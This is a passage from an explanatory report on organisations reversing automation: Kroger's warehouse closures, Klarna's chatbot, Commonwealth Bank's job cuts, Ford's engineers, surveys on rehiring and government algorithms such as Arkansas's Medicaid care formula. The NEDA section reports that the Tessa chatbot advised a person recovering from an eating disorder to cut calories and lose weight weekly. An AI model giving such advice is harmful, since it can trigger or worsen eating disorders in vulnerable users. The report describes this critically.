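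Amazon could close its shops more easily because it owned the technology. It had no supplier to compensate, and it could keep licensing the system to stadiums and hospitals, so what it had spent on developing the software was not all wasted. The cameras and sensors in the closed shops are presumably worth much less.

### How a robot warehouse works

Kroger's warehouses were a far larger commitment. In 2018 the chain partnered with Ocado, a British company that began as an online grocer and now sells its warehouse technology. They planned to build 20 automated centres in three years, according to Prenesti, a Sharecast reporter. Food Trade News' *Kroger Reports E-commerce Uptick Amidst Impairments* (2025) reports that they completed eight.

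In an Ocado warehouse, plastic bins of groceries stand in deep stacks beneath a metal grid. Wheeled robots drive across the top, lift out the bins needed for an order and carry them to a packing point, where a person or a robotic arm moves the items into the customer's bags. Vans deliver the orders to people's homes. For more distant towns, lorries carry batches of orders to a smaller depot, called a spoke, and vans deliver them from there.

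A robot warehouse needs a lot of customers because most of its costs are fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that one costs $30 million a year in rent, equipment and fees, however busy it is. That is $10 an order at three million orders a year and $30 at one million. Suppose also that paying someone to walk round an existing supermarket and fill the order costs $15 at either volume, because the hours rise and fall with the orders. The warehouse is then a third cheaper per order at three million orders a year, costs the same at two million and is twice as expensive at one million.

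The customers also have to live close together, because a driver with 20 deliveries in one suburb costs much less per order than one with eight deliveries across three counties. A nearby supermarket can sometimes deliver groceries in 30 minutes, but a warehouse an hour's drive away cannot.

One way to get enough orders for a new warehouse is to move a retailer's existing online orders into it. In July 2026 Ocado (2026) announced a centre that will do this for a European retailer, starting at just over half of its capacity. Kroger's centre at Groveland, Florida, opened in 2021 in a state where the chain had almost no supermarkets, so it had to attract mostly new customers. It also had few shops nearby to take over its orders if it failed.

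### Closing three of the eight

Kroger shut three of its spokes as early as March 2024, according to the trade magazine Chain Store Age. Its online business was growing fast but still losing money, and in 2025 the company began to review the automated network site by site, Supply Chain Dive reported. By then Rodney McMullen, the chief executive behind the project, had left. His interim successor, Ron Sargent, had not staked his reputation on the warehouses, which may have made it easier for him to ignore the money already spent on them.

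On 18 November 2025 Kroger (2025) announced that it would close its centres at Groveland, Pleasant Prairie (Wisconsin) and Frederick (Maryland) in January. The oldest had been open for less than five years and the newest for less than three. The company expected to record a charge of about $2.6 billion. Kroger's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the American financial regulator, reports a final charge of $2.497 billion, or $1.908 billion after tax.

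Most of Kroger's $2.6 billion charge was a write-down of assets it had paid for years before, though headlines presented the whole sum as the price of closing three warehouses. A write-down records that an asset is worth less than the company's accounts had shown, and no cash leaves the business when it is made. Kroger wrote down every automated centre it had, including the five it is keeping.

Kroger's payment to Ocado was a return cost. On the day of Kroger's announcement, Ocado (2025) said it expected to receive more than $250 million for the three closures, which would reduce its fees by about $50 million in the next financial year. The compensation was therefore worth at least five years of fees from those sites. By 5 December Kroger had also dropped a centre planned for Charlotte, North Carolina, and Ocado's *Update on Kroger Partnership* (2025) gave the combined payment as $350 million.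 Cancelling a warehouse that had never opened may therefore have cost Kroger up to $100 million. The train companies could drop their plan cheaply because they had signed no comparable contract.

Even the $350 million overstates what Kroger lost by leaving, because Kroger would have owed much of that money in later years if it had kept the sites open. Ocado described the sum as mainly a substitute for future fees, and Kroger recorded $246 million of it in its accounts as paying off lease obligations and similar debt.

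However, Kroger expects the closures and the move to delivery from shops to add about $400 million to its online operating profit in 2026. That would cover the payment to Ocado in less than a year. The estimate is a forecast by the managers who made the decision, so it deserves some caution. It may also include an accounting effect, because a warehouse with a lower book value produces smaller depreciation charges each year, which raises reported profit even if nothing else changes. But even half the expected gain would cover the payment within two years.

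### What took over from the robots

Kroger had never stopped filling online orders in its stores. By early 2026 customers could collect them from 2,408 of its 2,697 stores. For home delivery it expanded its agreements with Instacart, DoorDash and Uber Eats, whose couriers bring the orders from nearby stores. In the months before the closures, orders delivered within two hours had grown by more than 30%, according to Kroger's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), so customers were already moving towards fast delivery, which stores do best.

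Kroger reported that its online sales rose by 20% in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Grocery Dive puts online sales for the year at more than $16 billion, up from more than $13 billion. The announcement of the closures seems not to have driven many customers away. But the growth is little evidence of the effect of the closures themselves, because the three centres were still winding down for most of that quarter and sales had been growing at double-digit rates for more than a year.

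Kroger told investors that it expected to keep most of its online customers in places where it still had supermarkets, which excluded most of Florida. Deliveries there were due to end on 1 February 2026, according to AllMind's *Kroger announces unexpected closures ahead of holiday season*. More than 1,000 people were also expected to lose their jobs in the closures, according to a USA Today report cited in Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B*. Robot warehouses employ many packers and drivers, and when the work moved back to shops, it went to other people.

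The reversal was partial. Kroger kept five centres, near Cincinnati, Dallas, Atlanta, Denver and Detroit, and still plans to open one in Phoenix. Its accounts show that it did not expect any of its existing centres to earn back their book value. Keeping five can still make sense, because a centre with enough orders only has to do better from now on than the nearby shops would, after allowing for what Kroger would owe Ocado for leaving. Outsiders can't check whether all five will, and Kroger says it is still watching their performance.

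### What made leaving expensive

| | McDonald's voice ordering | Amazon's Go shops | Kroger's three closed centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Software in about 100 drive-throughs; headsets and tills still in use | Cameras and sensors throughout each shop; no tills | Purpose-built warehouses and robots |
| Contract | Partnership with IBM; terms not published | No outside supplier of the checkout system | $350 million to Ocado, including the cancelled Charlotte site |
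| Staff to take over | Already in every restaurant | None; the shops never had cashiers | Already in most supermarkets, plus outside couriers; very few in Florida |
| Time from announcement to closure | About six weeks | Five days for most shops | About ten weeks |

The return cost was higher for companies that had built more, because larger investments came with long contracts. A supplier that fits out a warehouse for one customer will want years of guaranteed fees, or compensation if the customer leaves early. The buildings and machines did not directly cause the return cost, and Kroger lost far more on its warehouses than it paid to leave them. Amazon also built a great deal, but it owed no such compensation for its checkout system because it was its own supplier.

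Whether people could take over the work did not depend on the size of the project. Kroger had spent billions and still had pickers in more than 2,000 supermarkets, while Amazon's much smaller Go shops had nobody who could step in. Even within Kroger, the same kind of warehouse had a fallback in Wisconsin but almost none in Florida.

None of the three took long to shut down once the company had decided to, but reaching the decision took longer. Kroger announced that it would close whole centres about 20 months after closing its first spokes, and it kept losing money online in the meantime. Sargent told analysts that the company had not put enough money into new supermarkets because so much had gone into fulfilment centres. The $2.5 billion doesn't include the returns Kroger missed by investing too little in new supermarkets, and closing warehouses now can't recover them.

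Kroger has since become more careful with machines. It plans to test smaller ones inside busy supermarkets, where it could remove them from one shop at a time. It is moving faster with AI in its offices. In October 2026 it said that it would cut 3,000 corporate jobs over three years as it makes more use of AI, according to KIRO 7's *Kroger to lay off 3,000 corporate employees over 3 years* (2026). If the AI does that work badly, Kroger will have to hire people, because it won't have other office staff already doing the same job in 2,000 other places.

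## Staff called back after AI took over their work

AI software can take over office and phone work without any change to a building, so an employer that wants to return the work to people has no tills to reinstall or warehouse to close. The cost of going back depends almost entirely on whether the employer can still find people who know the job, and on what terms they will do it.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting customer service agents again after saying that its chatbot did the work of 700 agents. An Australian bank restored 45 jobs within weeks of cutting them. Ford spent three years adding experienced engineers. An American charity switched off its chatbot but never reopened the helpline it had closed.

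### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, which lets online shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month. That was two-thirds of the company's chats, and Klarna said it equalled the work of 700 full-time agents. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told CBS News (*Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*) that the company would spend $40 million less on customer service that year than it had planned.

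Klarna had never employed those 700 agents. It bought customer service from large outside suppliers, and Siemiatkowski said its average need had fallen from 3,000 agents to a little over 2,000. A drop of 700 would have left 2,300, so the figures don't quite match, but either way Klarna still needed more than 2,000 agents. The assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but replaced only about a quarter of the agents, presumably because it finished the short, simple chats and passed the long ones to people.

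Klarna's own workforce was shrinking too, but because the company had stopped recruiting in October 2023 and wasn't replacing people who left. By December 2024, according to Fortune (2024), Siemiatkowski was promising the remaining staff faster pay rises, funded by the savings. Press accounts often conflate the two stories. CX Dive, a trade publication on customer service, wrote that Klarna had laid off workers when it committed fully to AI. Siemiatkowski said that Klarna's layoffs, of about 800 people, came in 2022, had nothing to do with the assistant and included no customer service agents.

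In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had paid too much attention to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna would now recruit people so that a customer could always reach one. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reported that it had only two new freelance agents. They worked under what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup", in which agents choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, for pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41, presumably an hour). Klarna still wasn't replacing office staff who left, and a spokesperson described it as "very much still AI-first".

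This was at most a partial reversal. CX Dive reported that the assistant was still handling two-thirds of customer inquiries that month, the same share as at its launch. Siemiatkowski said he hoped the new agents would eventually replace the thousands who worked for Klarna through outside suppliers, and to that extent they would take work from other people rather than from the software.

The assistant has since taken on more work. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved it about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Klarna was growing quickly, so the assistant may have been doing more work without taking a larger share of it. Either way, Klarna would not have reached that figure if it had been giving up on its chatbot.

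It is harder to say whether quality ever fell. Klarna claimed in its report for the first quarter of 2025 that there had been "no drop in consumer satisfaction" since the assistant's launch, which is hard to reconcile with what its chief executive had told Bloomberg shortly before. CX Dive reported customers' complaints that the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't deal with complicated problems. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested it in 2024 and found that it repeated Klarna's help pages accurately and then passed him to a person, so it worked mainly as a filter. These accounts are compatible, because if most questions are simple, average satisfaction can stay high even when the minority of customers with a frozen account or a disputed refund are served badly.

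Klarna could change course cheaply because the companies it outsourced to had never stopped answering its customers. More than 2,000 human agents already knew its products, and it could buy more or less of their time. Freelancers who choose their own hours are even cheaper to add or drop. Outsourcing therefore gave Klarna a good deal of option value. The agents bore part of the burden, because a company can only be this flexible if the people who work for it have little job security.

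### Forty-five jobs at an Australian bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had less freedom, because the jobs it tried to cut were held by its own unionised employees. In July 2025 the bank said it no longer needed 45 customer service roles because a new AI voice bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. But at the time it was offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026). *The Boomerang* (thesythesis.ai) reports that the Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and took the dispute to a tribunal. On 21 August the bank restored the jobs, apologised and admitted its assessment had been wrong.

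The bank's case for cutting 45 jobs looks weak even if the bot did remove 2,000 calls a week. That is about nine calls per person per working day. An agent who takes 30 calls a day handles 150 in a five-day week, so 2,000 calls would occupy about 13 agents. The bank would need another reason to cut the other 32 jobs, unless these calls were unusually long or the staff spent much of their time on other work.

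The union mainly contributed information. Customers and shareholders could not check the bank's claim about call volumes, but the people answering the phones knew how long the queues were and who was working overtime. A formal dispute also meant the bank would have to defend its numbers to someone outside the company. Without the union, 45 people might have left quietly, and the bank might have hired others a few months later under a different job title.

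The bank spent very little money on reversing the job cuts, because it did so about a month after announcing them and didn't have to recruit or train replacements. Staff could keep their jobs, move to other roles in the bank or leave. The bank kept the voice bot, so this too was a partial reversal.

### The helpline that did not come back

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had run a helpline for more than 20 years. A handful of paid staff trained and supervised up to 200 volunteers, who answered calls and messages. In March 2023, days after the staff voted to unionize, NEDA told them it would close the helpline on 1 June. Visitors to its website would still have Tessa, a chatbot it had offered since 2022. Managers said that more and more callers were in crisis, some of them suicidal, and cited concerns about legal liability and about leaving such calls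 to volunteers.

Researchers had designed Tessa for a much narrower job, leading people through a fixed course of exercises on body image with replies that experts had written in advance. In a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, those who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. This was decent evidence that the course helped, but not that Tessa could answer whatever a frightened parent might ask. Cass, the company that ran the software, later said it had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. NEDA said Cass had never told it about the change.

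Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder, published the advice Tessa had given her. It included losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she needed. Dieting like this can bring on an eating disorder or make one worse. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, within about a day of Maxwell's post.

When NEDA withdrew Tessa, its helpline still had two days to run. NEDA closed the helpline and did not reopen it, and its website later directed people to helplines run by other charities. Tessa is one of the 40 algorithms in the study by Johnson and colleagues. Its withdrawal isn't a reversal by the definition used here, because NEDA did not give the work to anyone on its own staff.

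NEDA could have reversed its automation more easily than most employers, because its staff had asked to stay, its volunteers were trained and the phone lines existed. But it no longer wanted to run a helpline, for reasons that had little to do with the chatbot. When an organisation uses automation to get out of a service it finds expensive or risky, it won't bring the service back if the automation fails. In this case, that mainly harmed people with eating disorders, who had no say in the decision.

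### Ford's engineers

Ford relied increasingly on automated systems to check vehicle quality, and the results disappointed it. In June 2026 the company said it had added about 350 veteran engineers to find likely failures before a part reached the factory floor. Charles Poon, a vice president, said Ford had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a good car.

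According to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), Ford hired, promoted or brought back 350 engineers over three years, and many, though not all, were former employees. Some had evidently never left, so the number who lost a job to software and later got it back could be far lower than 350. Many accounts instead say that Ford fired 350 engineers and then begged them to return. Illingworth, for instance, writes that the company let its veterans go and put 350 of them back in June.

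Ford also kept using the software. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that AI "has been an important part of our quality gains", along with its staff's expertise (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*). Ford added people to work alongside the software, as shops did when they put attendants next to self-checkouts.

It seems to have paid off. The chief executive, Jim Farley, said that lower warranty and recall costs were worth "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. In the same month, Ford came first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's annual study of faults in new cars, for the first time in 16 years. If each engineer costs $250,000 a year, which is a generous estimate, all 350 cost less than $90 million a year, and they would pay for themselves even if they were responsible for only a third of a $300 million saving. But Ford also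 improved its software and designs over the same period, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the saving came from the engineers.

Unlike a cashier, an engineer who can tell from a drawing where a part will crack has usually spent decades learning how. Ford could go back to relying on such engineers because enough of them were still working or could be persuaded to come out of retirement.

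### Where the 55% comes from

Four cases are little evidence of how often this happens, and Bussewitz writes that it is hard to know. Most of the available numbers come from surveys, and the one journalists repeat most is that 55% of companies regret cutting jobs for AI. Some attribute it to Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, and others to Forrester, a technology research and advisory firm.

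The earliest source is Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), a press release from 29 April. It reports a polling company's survey of 1,163 senior leaders at medium and large organisations in eight countries and territories. Of these, 39% said they had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group said they had made wrong decisions about those redundancies. That is about 250 people, or 21% of those surveyed.

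Managers can admit to wrong decisions about redundancies without regretting the layoffs as a whole. A manager who cut 100 jobs and later concluded that five were the wrong ones could truthfully report wrong decisions and still be pleased about the other 95. Orgvue itself encouraged the broader reading, that leaders regretted the layoffs themselves, by adding that the findings "suggest leaders regret questionable redundancy decisions". Three weeks later Shein (2025), in *‘We Acted Too Quickly’*, wrote simply that 55% of the companies that had laid people off now regretted it.

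Forrester used the same number in a late 2025 report on the future of work. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* attributed it to Forrester, then cited Orgvue's survey as further research supporting the same conclusion. By August 2026, Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, was crediting only Forrester and applying the figure to "employers", which makes it sound like more than half of all employers.

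Forrester's public summary of its predictions includes neither the 55% figure nor a survey that could have produced it. Forrester was more likely repeating Orgvue's figure than reporting a separate survey that reached the same percentage by chance, so anyone who cites both is probably counting the same 250 managers twice.

### What the surveys asked

Other surveys cover rehiring itself. Orgvue published a second survey in *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026). Careerminds, which helps dismissed employees find new work, published *AI-led layoffs* (2026), and the staffing agency Robert Half described its results in *The AI hiring paradox*. SHL, which makes tests for job applicants, surveyed workers instead of managers, and SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes SHL's method.

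| Sponsor | Who answered | When | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgvue | 1,163 senior leaders in eight countries and territories | February–March 2025 | 55% of those who had cut jobs because of AI said they made wrong decisions |
| Orgvue | 300 HR managers in the US | September 2025 | 32% of organisations that had cut jobs in the hope of AI savings had rehired |
| Careerminds | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the past year | February 2026 | 68% of organisations with AI-led layoffs had rehired for at least a quarter of the roles |
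| Robert Half | More than 2,000 hiring managers in the US | Mid-2026 | About 30% had cut roles and later restored them (reports differ on 30% of whom) |
| SHL | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | June–July 2026 | 16% said their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them back |

The meaning of the Robert Half result depends heavily on which employers it covers. The company's own article says that "3 in 10 employers" had cut positions after adopting AI and later added them back, and TechSpot likewise gives 29% of the companies surveyed. But InternetUA's *Майже кожен п’ятий американець, якого замінив ШІ, отримав пропозицію повернутися* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Fortune's reporting, gives 32% of managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI. The narrower version is easier to believe. If 39% of organisations had cut jobs for AI, as in Orgvue's first survey, about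 three-quarters of them would have had to restore roles to make up 30% of all employers. Cuts seem to have been even rarer in customer service, where only 20% of the 321 service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner (2026) had reduced their number of agents because of AI.

On that reading, Robert Half and Orgvue both found that about three in ten organisations that cut jobs for AI have since restored some of them. Careerminds found more than twice that share, perhaps partly because it surveyed only people who had recently carried out layoffs, and AI may have been just one of several causes at many of their organisations.

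Careerminds also reports that employers change their minds quickly, since only 2.1% of those that rehired had waited more than a year. But everyone surveyed had made layoffs within the past 12 months, so hardly any could have waited longer.

The same problem affects its financial figures. Among organisations that rehired, 30.9% said it had cost them more than the layoffs saved, 42.4% had broken even and 26.7% had come out ahead. An employer pays severance and recruitment costs at once but saves wages month by month, so a survey taken within the first year will find few employers that have come out ahead. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) cites another Orgvue figure, that companies spend $1.27 for every dollar they save through layoffs. That figure is difficult to judge without knowing how many years of saved wages it includes.

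### Thirty million Americans?

In the American half of SHL's survey sample, 19% of 1,029 people said that AI had replaced them and their employer had then invited them back, as did 13% in Britain. These figures count invitations to return, which some people presumably declined.

About 160 million people in the United States have a job, so 19% would be roughly 30 million people. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 49,135 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first four months of 2026, and slightly more in the whole of 2025, according to Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*. The count leaves out cuts that companies don't announce or explain, but 30 million is still about 300 times the total for both periods. Some respondents probably had something milder in mind, such as temporarily losing a few tasks or shifts to software,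 and people who take online surveys for a small reward don't always read the question carefully.

In the headline of *‘AI rebounding’*, Hong (2026) states that nearly 20% of the American workers *whom AI replaced* are being invited back. That number would be believable, but it doesn't match SHL's method, in which the 19% is a share of all American respondents.

Employment records are a more reliable guide to rehiring than people's memories. Axios reported in November 2025 that Visier, a company that analyses workforce data, had looked at 2.4 million employees of 142 companies and found that 5.3% of those laid off later returned to the same employer. The rate had been fairly stable since 2018, long before chatbots could do office work, but had recently risen slightly, and Visier couldn't say why.

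Visier's 5.3% covers layoffs for every reason and counts a return only if the same person comes back, so it misses jobs that employers refilled with new people. It is still consistent with the three in ten from Orgvue and Robert Half, which counts companies. A company that cuts 100 jobs and restores five counts as having rehired, even though 95 of those jobs are still gone. Probably a sizeable minority of employers that cut jobs for AI have had to restore some, but only a small share of the workers who left have their old jobs back.

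### Who pays for the surveys

All these surveys come from companies that benefit from a finding that employers dismissed people rashly and now need help. Robert Half earns money when employers hire. Orgvue and SHL sell tools for working out what employees do and how well they do it. Careerminds closes its report by recommending its own planning software, but it also benefits from layoffs, since its main business depends on them.

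A survey's sponsor can get a convenient result without inventing data, because it picks the respondents, words the question, writes the headline and can leave a dull result unpublished. Careerminds headed its cost figures with the claim that 75% of organisations found the layoffs "cost more than they saved". In its own figures, the share is 30.9%, and it reaches 73% only if organisations that broke even are included.

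Many so-called AI layoffs also had little to do with AI. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, reported by the New Jersey business association NJBIA, 59% admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining cuts because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money trouble. In Orgvue's second survey, 43% of organisations named economic conditions as the main reason for redundancies and 31% named restructuring. Angelo reported that, among 350 executives of large companies surveyed by Gartner, those with high returns from AI had cut jobs at nearly the same rate as those with low or negative returns, which would be surprising if the software's abilities had led to the cuts.

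Suppose a company dismisses 50 people because sales are down, blames AI, and hires 50 more when sales recover. A survey will count this as a failed automation that was reversed, even though software never did the work. InternetUA's summary of Robert Half's results contains some evidence of this. Among managers whose companies had restored roles, 39% gave growing demand as a reason, 40% said the AI lacked knowledge of the organisation, and 38% said the work had needed more human checking than they expected. Managers could give several reasons, so the figures for growing demand and for problems with the AI overlap.

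Writers sometimes also count hiring for other work as a reversal. Illingworth lists IBM with Ford and Commonwealth Bank because IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. But IBM's internal chatbot still answers 94% of employees' questions about matters such as leave and pay, and the new recruits aren't being hired to do that work.

The surveys could also undercount reversals, though nobody has measured by how much. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that some companies rehire quietly because their shareholders had liked the cuts. A manager who has hidden a reversal from investors may not mention it to a pollster either.

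### Forecasts are not findings

Predictions from Gartner and Forrester are analysts' expectations, though articles about rehiring often present them alongside survey results as if they were the same kind of evidence. The firms don't explain in their public summaries how the analysts arrived at their numbers.

In a February 2026 press release about customer service, Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had blamed AI for job cuts would rehire people to do similar work under different titles. If the forecast holds in customer service, and only a fifth of service leaders have cut staff because of AI, about one service department in ten will have cut and rehired. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) covers a second Gartner forecast, made in the autumn, that employers will need to rehire 30% of the employees AI displaced, by 2029 according to SmarterArticles.

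Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecasts that half of AI-attributed layoffs will be "quietly reversed". A later Forrester press release, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, put the share at "over half".

The two firms count different things. Suppose ten companies each cut 100 jobs because of AI. If five of them rehire ten people each, half the companies have rehired and Gartner's February forecast is correct, but only 50 of the 1,000 jobs have returned. For Gartner's autumn forecast to be correct, 300 jobs would have to return, and for Forrester's, 500. Someone who reads only that "half" will be reversed can't tell which of these outcomes is meant.

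### On what terms people return

Gartner expects rehiring to cost employers more than before, while Forrester expects the jobs to come back abroad or at lower wages. The headline of Stan's article stated Forrester's prediction as fact, saying that employers were paying people less to come back, but the article gives no figures on what returning workers earn.

Some of the jobs replaced by AI will quite likely return as jobs abroad, given how much customer service companies already outsource, but so far this is mostly a forecast. Forrester's main example of cheap labour behind supposed automation, quoted by ITPro, is the team in India that worked on Amazon's cashierless shops. Amazon disputes what the team did, and the team worked there while the system was running, so these weren't jobs that returned after it failed. Klarna isn't a good example either. It recruited freelancers in Sweden, at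 hourly pay that is hardly low for customer service, though it didn't promise them regular hours.

Workers replaced by AI hope for better terms if they are called back, though employers don't have to grant them. In SHL's survey, 51% of these workers would want a substantial pay rise to go back, 42% would want written guarantees of job security, and 40% would want to know exactly how the employer planned to use AI in their role. Only 8% would refuse outright to return.

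Whether a reversal helps the workers who were replaced will depend on how many other people could do the job. Ford wanted engineers with decades of experience designing cars, and such people can largely set their own pay. But a company that wants somebody to explain its refund policy can train a person in another country within weeks. This second kind of return is cheap for the employer, and an outsider adding up the figures would count it as a successful reversal, even though the person who lost the job did not get it back.

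An employer can avoid this bargaining by moving people to other work instead of dismissing them, as the invented shop did with the cashiers it sent to stock shelves. In the Careerminds survey, about half of respondents thought that up to a quarter of the people they dismissed could have moved to another role, and a further 28% thought that between a quarter and a half could have. At 55% of the organisations, nobody had formally discussed moving people to other roles.

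## Government decision systems stopped by courts and protest

The employers who called staff back could do so at any time, and most had a commercial reason to. Government departments are under less pressure to reverse a faulty system. A disabled woman who loses hours of home care to a faulty formula can't switch to another provider, and the department saves money on every hour it wrongly cuts. She has to persuade someone with power over the department to act, which can take years.

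### Why governments cancelled 61 systems

Redden and colleagues, who collected the 61 cases described earlier, also recorded what influenced each decision to pause or cancel a system. On average, they listed between two and three reasons per system.

| Reason for pausing or cancelling | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
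| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the product | 3 |

Doubts about effectiveness are the most common reason given for cancelling these systems, but that doesn't show that officials usually catch the problems themselves. The reasons overlap, and nearly every system that an official body criticised had also drawn critical press coverage. An embarrassed agency may also prefer to say that its software underperformed rather than admit that campaigners were right. Some officials did look for faults. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outsiders to review crime-prediction software during a trial, and their findings contributed to the state's decision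 not to adopt the software.

Lawsuits stopped fewer systems than the table suggests. In nine of the 19 cases of legal action, a city council had passed a ban on facial recognition or predictive policing (software that forecasts crime). That leaves about ten systems that court cases or formal complaints helped to end.

The list is also getting old, since the team finished its searches in September 2020, before governments could experiment with chatbots like ChatGPT. Just over half the cases come from North America, and just over half concern policing and the law, largely because so many places had restricted facial recognition. The table also includes the bans imposed in advance, so not all the reasons it lists are reasons for reversal.

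### How campaigns against algorithms unfold

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns and found six phases, which can overlap or repeat. A campaign starts with discovery, when people learn that a system exists or what it is doing to them. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public heard about it. In the diagnosis phase, critics gather evidence. Legal aid groups in Missouri worked with researchers and home care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect their care. In the dissemination phase, campaigners try to get other people to notice. Two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about tools that predict child maltreatment, Oregon decided to end its four-year pilot of one.

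Owners then respond to their critics, in court or on social media, in a phase the researchers call dialogue. Some begin by denying the harm. Next they decide whether to repair the system, leave it alone or abandon it. Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. When courts or regulators forced owners to stop, the process took much longer, often several years. In the last phase, death, the owner winds the system down and the people it harmed may seek redress.

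The researchers compared systems that ended quickly with those that ended slowly, and identified seven factors that seemed to matter. Systems ended sooner when the people affected used them directly than when officials used them on people who might not know the systems existed. Early public notice, access for independent testers and timely press coverage also helped. Critics could campaign more effectively when they knew what an owner wanted from a system, such as lower spending on care, and could argue against it. New laws that banned a type of algorithm outright worked faster than suing under existing laws, which is also expensive. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to settle a case about home care budgets.

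The seventh factor, how much else depends on the system, has the most to do with how hard it is to go back. Other systems don't usually depend on a chatbot, and NEDA could take Tessa down within about a day. But when an agency uses a formula to decide how much care people receive, it can't switch the formula off without another way to decide. Johnson and colleagues call this a domino effect, and advise owners to plan and budget for a fallback in advance.

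These cases can't show how much each factor contributes, because several tend to occur together. For example, chatbots are stand-alone systems, and outsiders can also easily test them and share their mistakes online. The team found its cases in research articles, three databases of AI incidents and conversations with experts, then searched specifically for cases outside the United States and Europe. It stopped adding cases when they no longer raised new themes. That is a sensible way to find out what can happen in a campaign, but not how often it happens. The team also searched in English, so it probably missed campaigns outside English-speaking countries.

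### Arkansas had nurses but no permission to use them

Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people in Arkansas wash, eat and get out of bed. Until 2016, nurses from the state's Department of Human Services used their own judgement to decide how many hours each person needed. That January the department merged two care programmes into ARChoices and began setting the hours with an algorithm. It sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and their answers to a questionnaire, and most were limited to fewer than 40 hours a week.

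About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, generally of 20% to 50%, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer who led the campaign against the algorithm. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) records that the people who sued put their average loss at 43%. Both figures come from one side of the dispute, but the department didn't deny there had been problems. It could point to one benefit, as the merger had cleared a waiting list of 554 people.

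Individual appeals achieved little. A state legislator said that 281 people had appealed in two years and nine had won. According to a disability rights lawyer, people could win only by showing that the state had sent them a faulty notice or that a nurse had recorded their answers wrongly. Appeals therefore left the formula itself unchanged. Even a successful appeal didn't help the next person, a problem that Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* identifies in automated care decisions generally.

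Seven recipients sued in January 2017 with help from Legal Aid of Arkansas. Within two weeks, Judge Wendell Griffen stopped the department from cutting their hours, but his order protected only those seven. He did not bar the department from using the algorithm statewide until 14 May 2018, when it had been in use for more than two years.

Griffen had found that the department failed to give the public proper notice of the change, not that the algorithm was unfair. The department could correct this by giving notice and adopting the same rule again, and within days it tried to do so through an emergency procedure. Griffen suspended the emergency rule and found the department in contempt of court, but the state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*).

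Legal Aid thought the obvious solution was to let nurses decide again, since the department still had them. But in June 2018 an official at the federal agency that oversees Medicaid wrote that the agency had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", as reported in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Kevin De Liban, Legal Aid's lawyer, replied that federal rules didn't require an algorithm and that the official had been answering a "slanted" letter from the state. He may have been right about the law, but the state had a strong reason to obey because the federal government normally paid about 70% of the programme's cost and could withhold the money.

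On the day Arkansas launched the algorithm, it gave up the legal authority to go back to relying on nurses' judgement. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, federal officials approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool, and the approvals for the two older programmes expired at the same time. Arkansas still had its nurses, so its obstacle was different from that of the invented shop in the first section, which could not go back because its cashiers had left.

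With neither method available, the department stopped assessing people. In June 2018 it had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 people overdue for their annual assessment. By the end of August those numbers had risen to 1,869 and 2,411, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, and a state official said that several people had gone into institutions while waiting for hours of care. De Liban knew of two others who had gone into institutions because of the algorithm's cuts. Stopping the algorithm was probably still right, given how many people had lost care, but because there was no fallback, the court's order shifted some of the harm onto new applicants.

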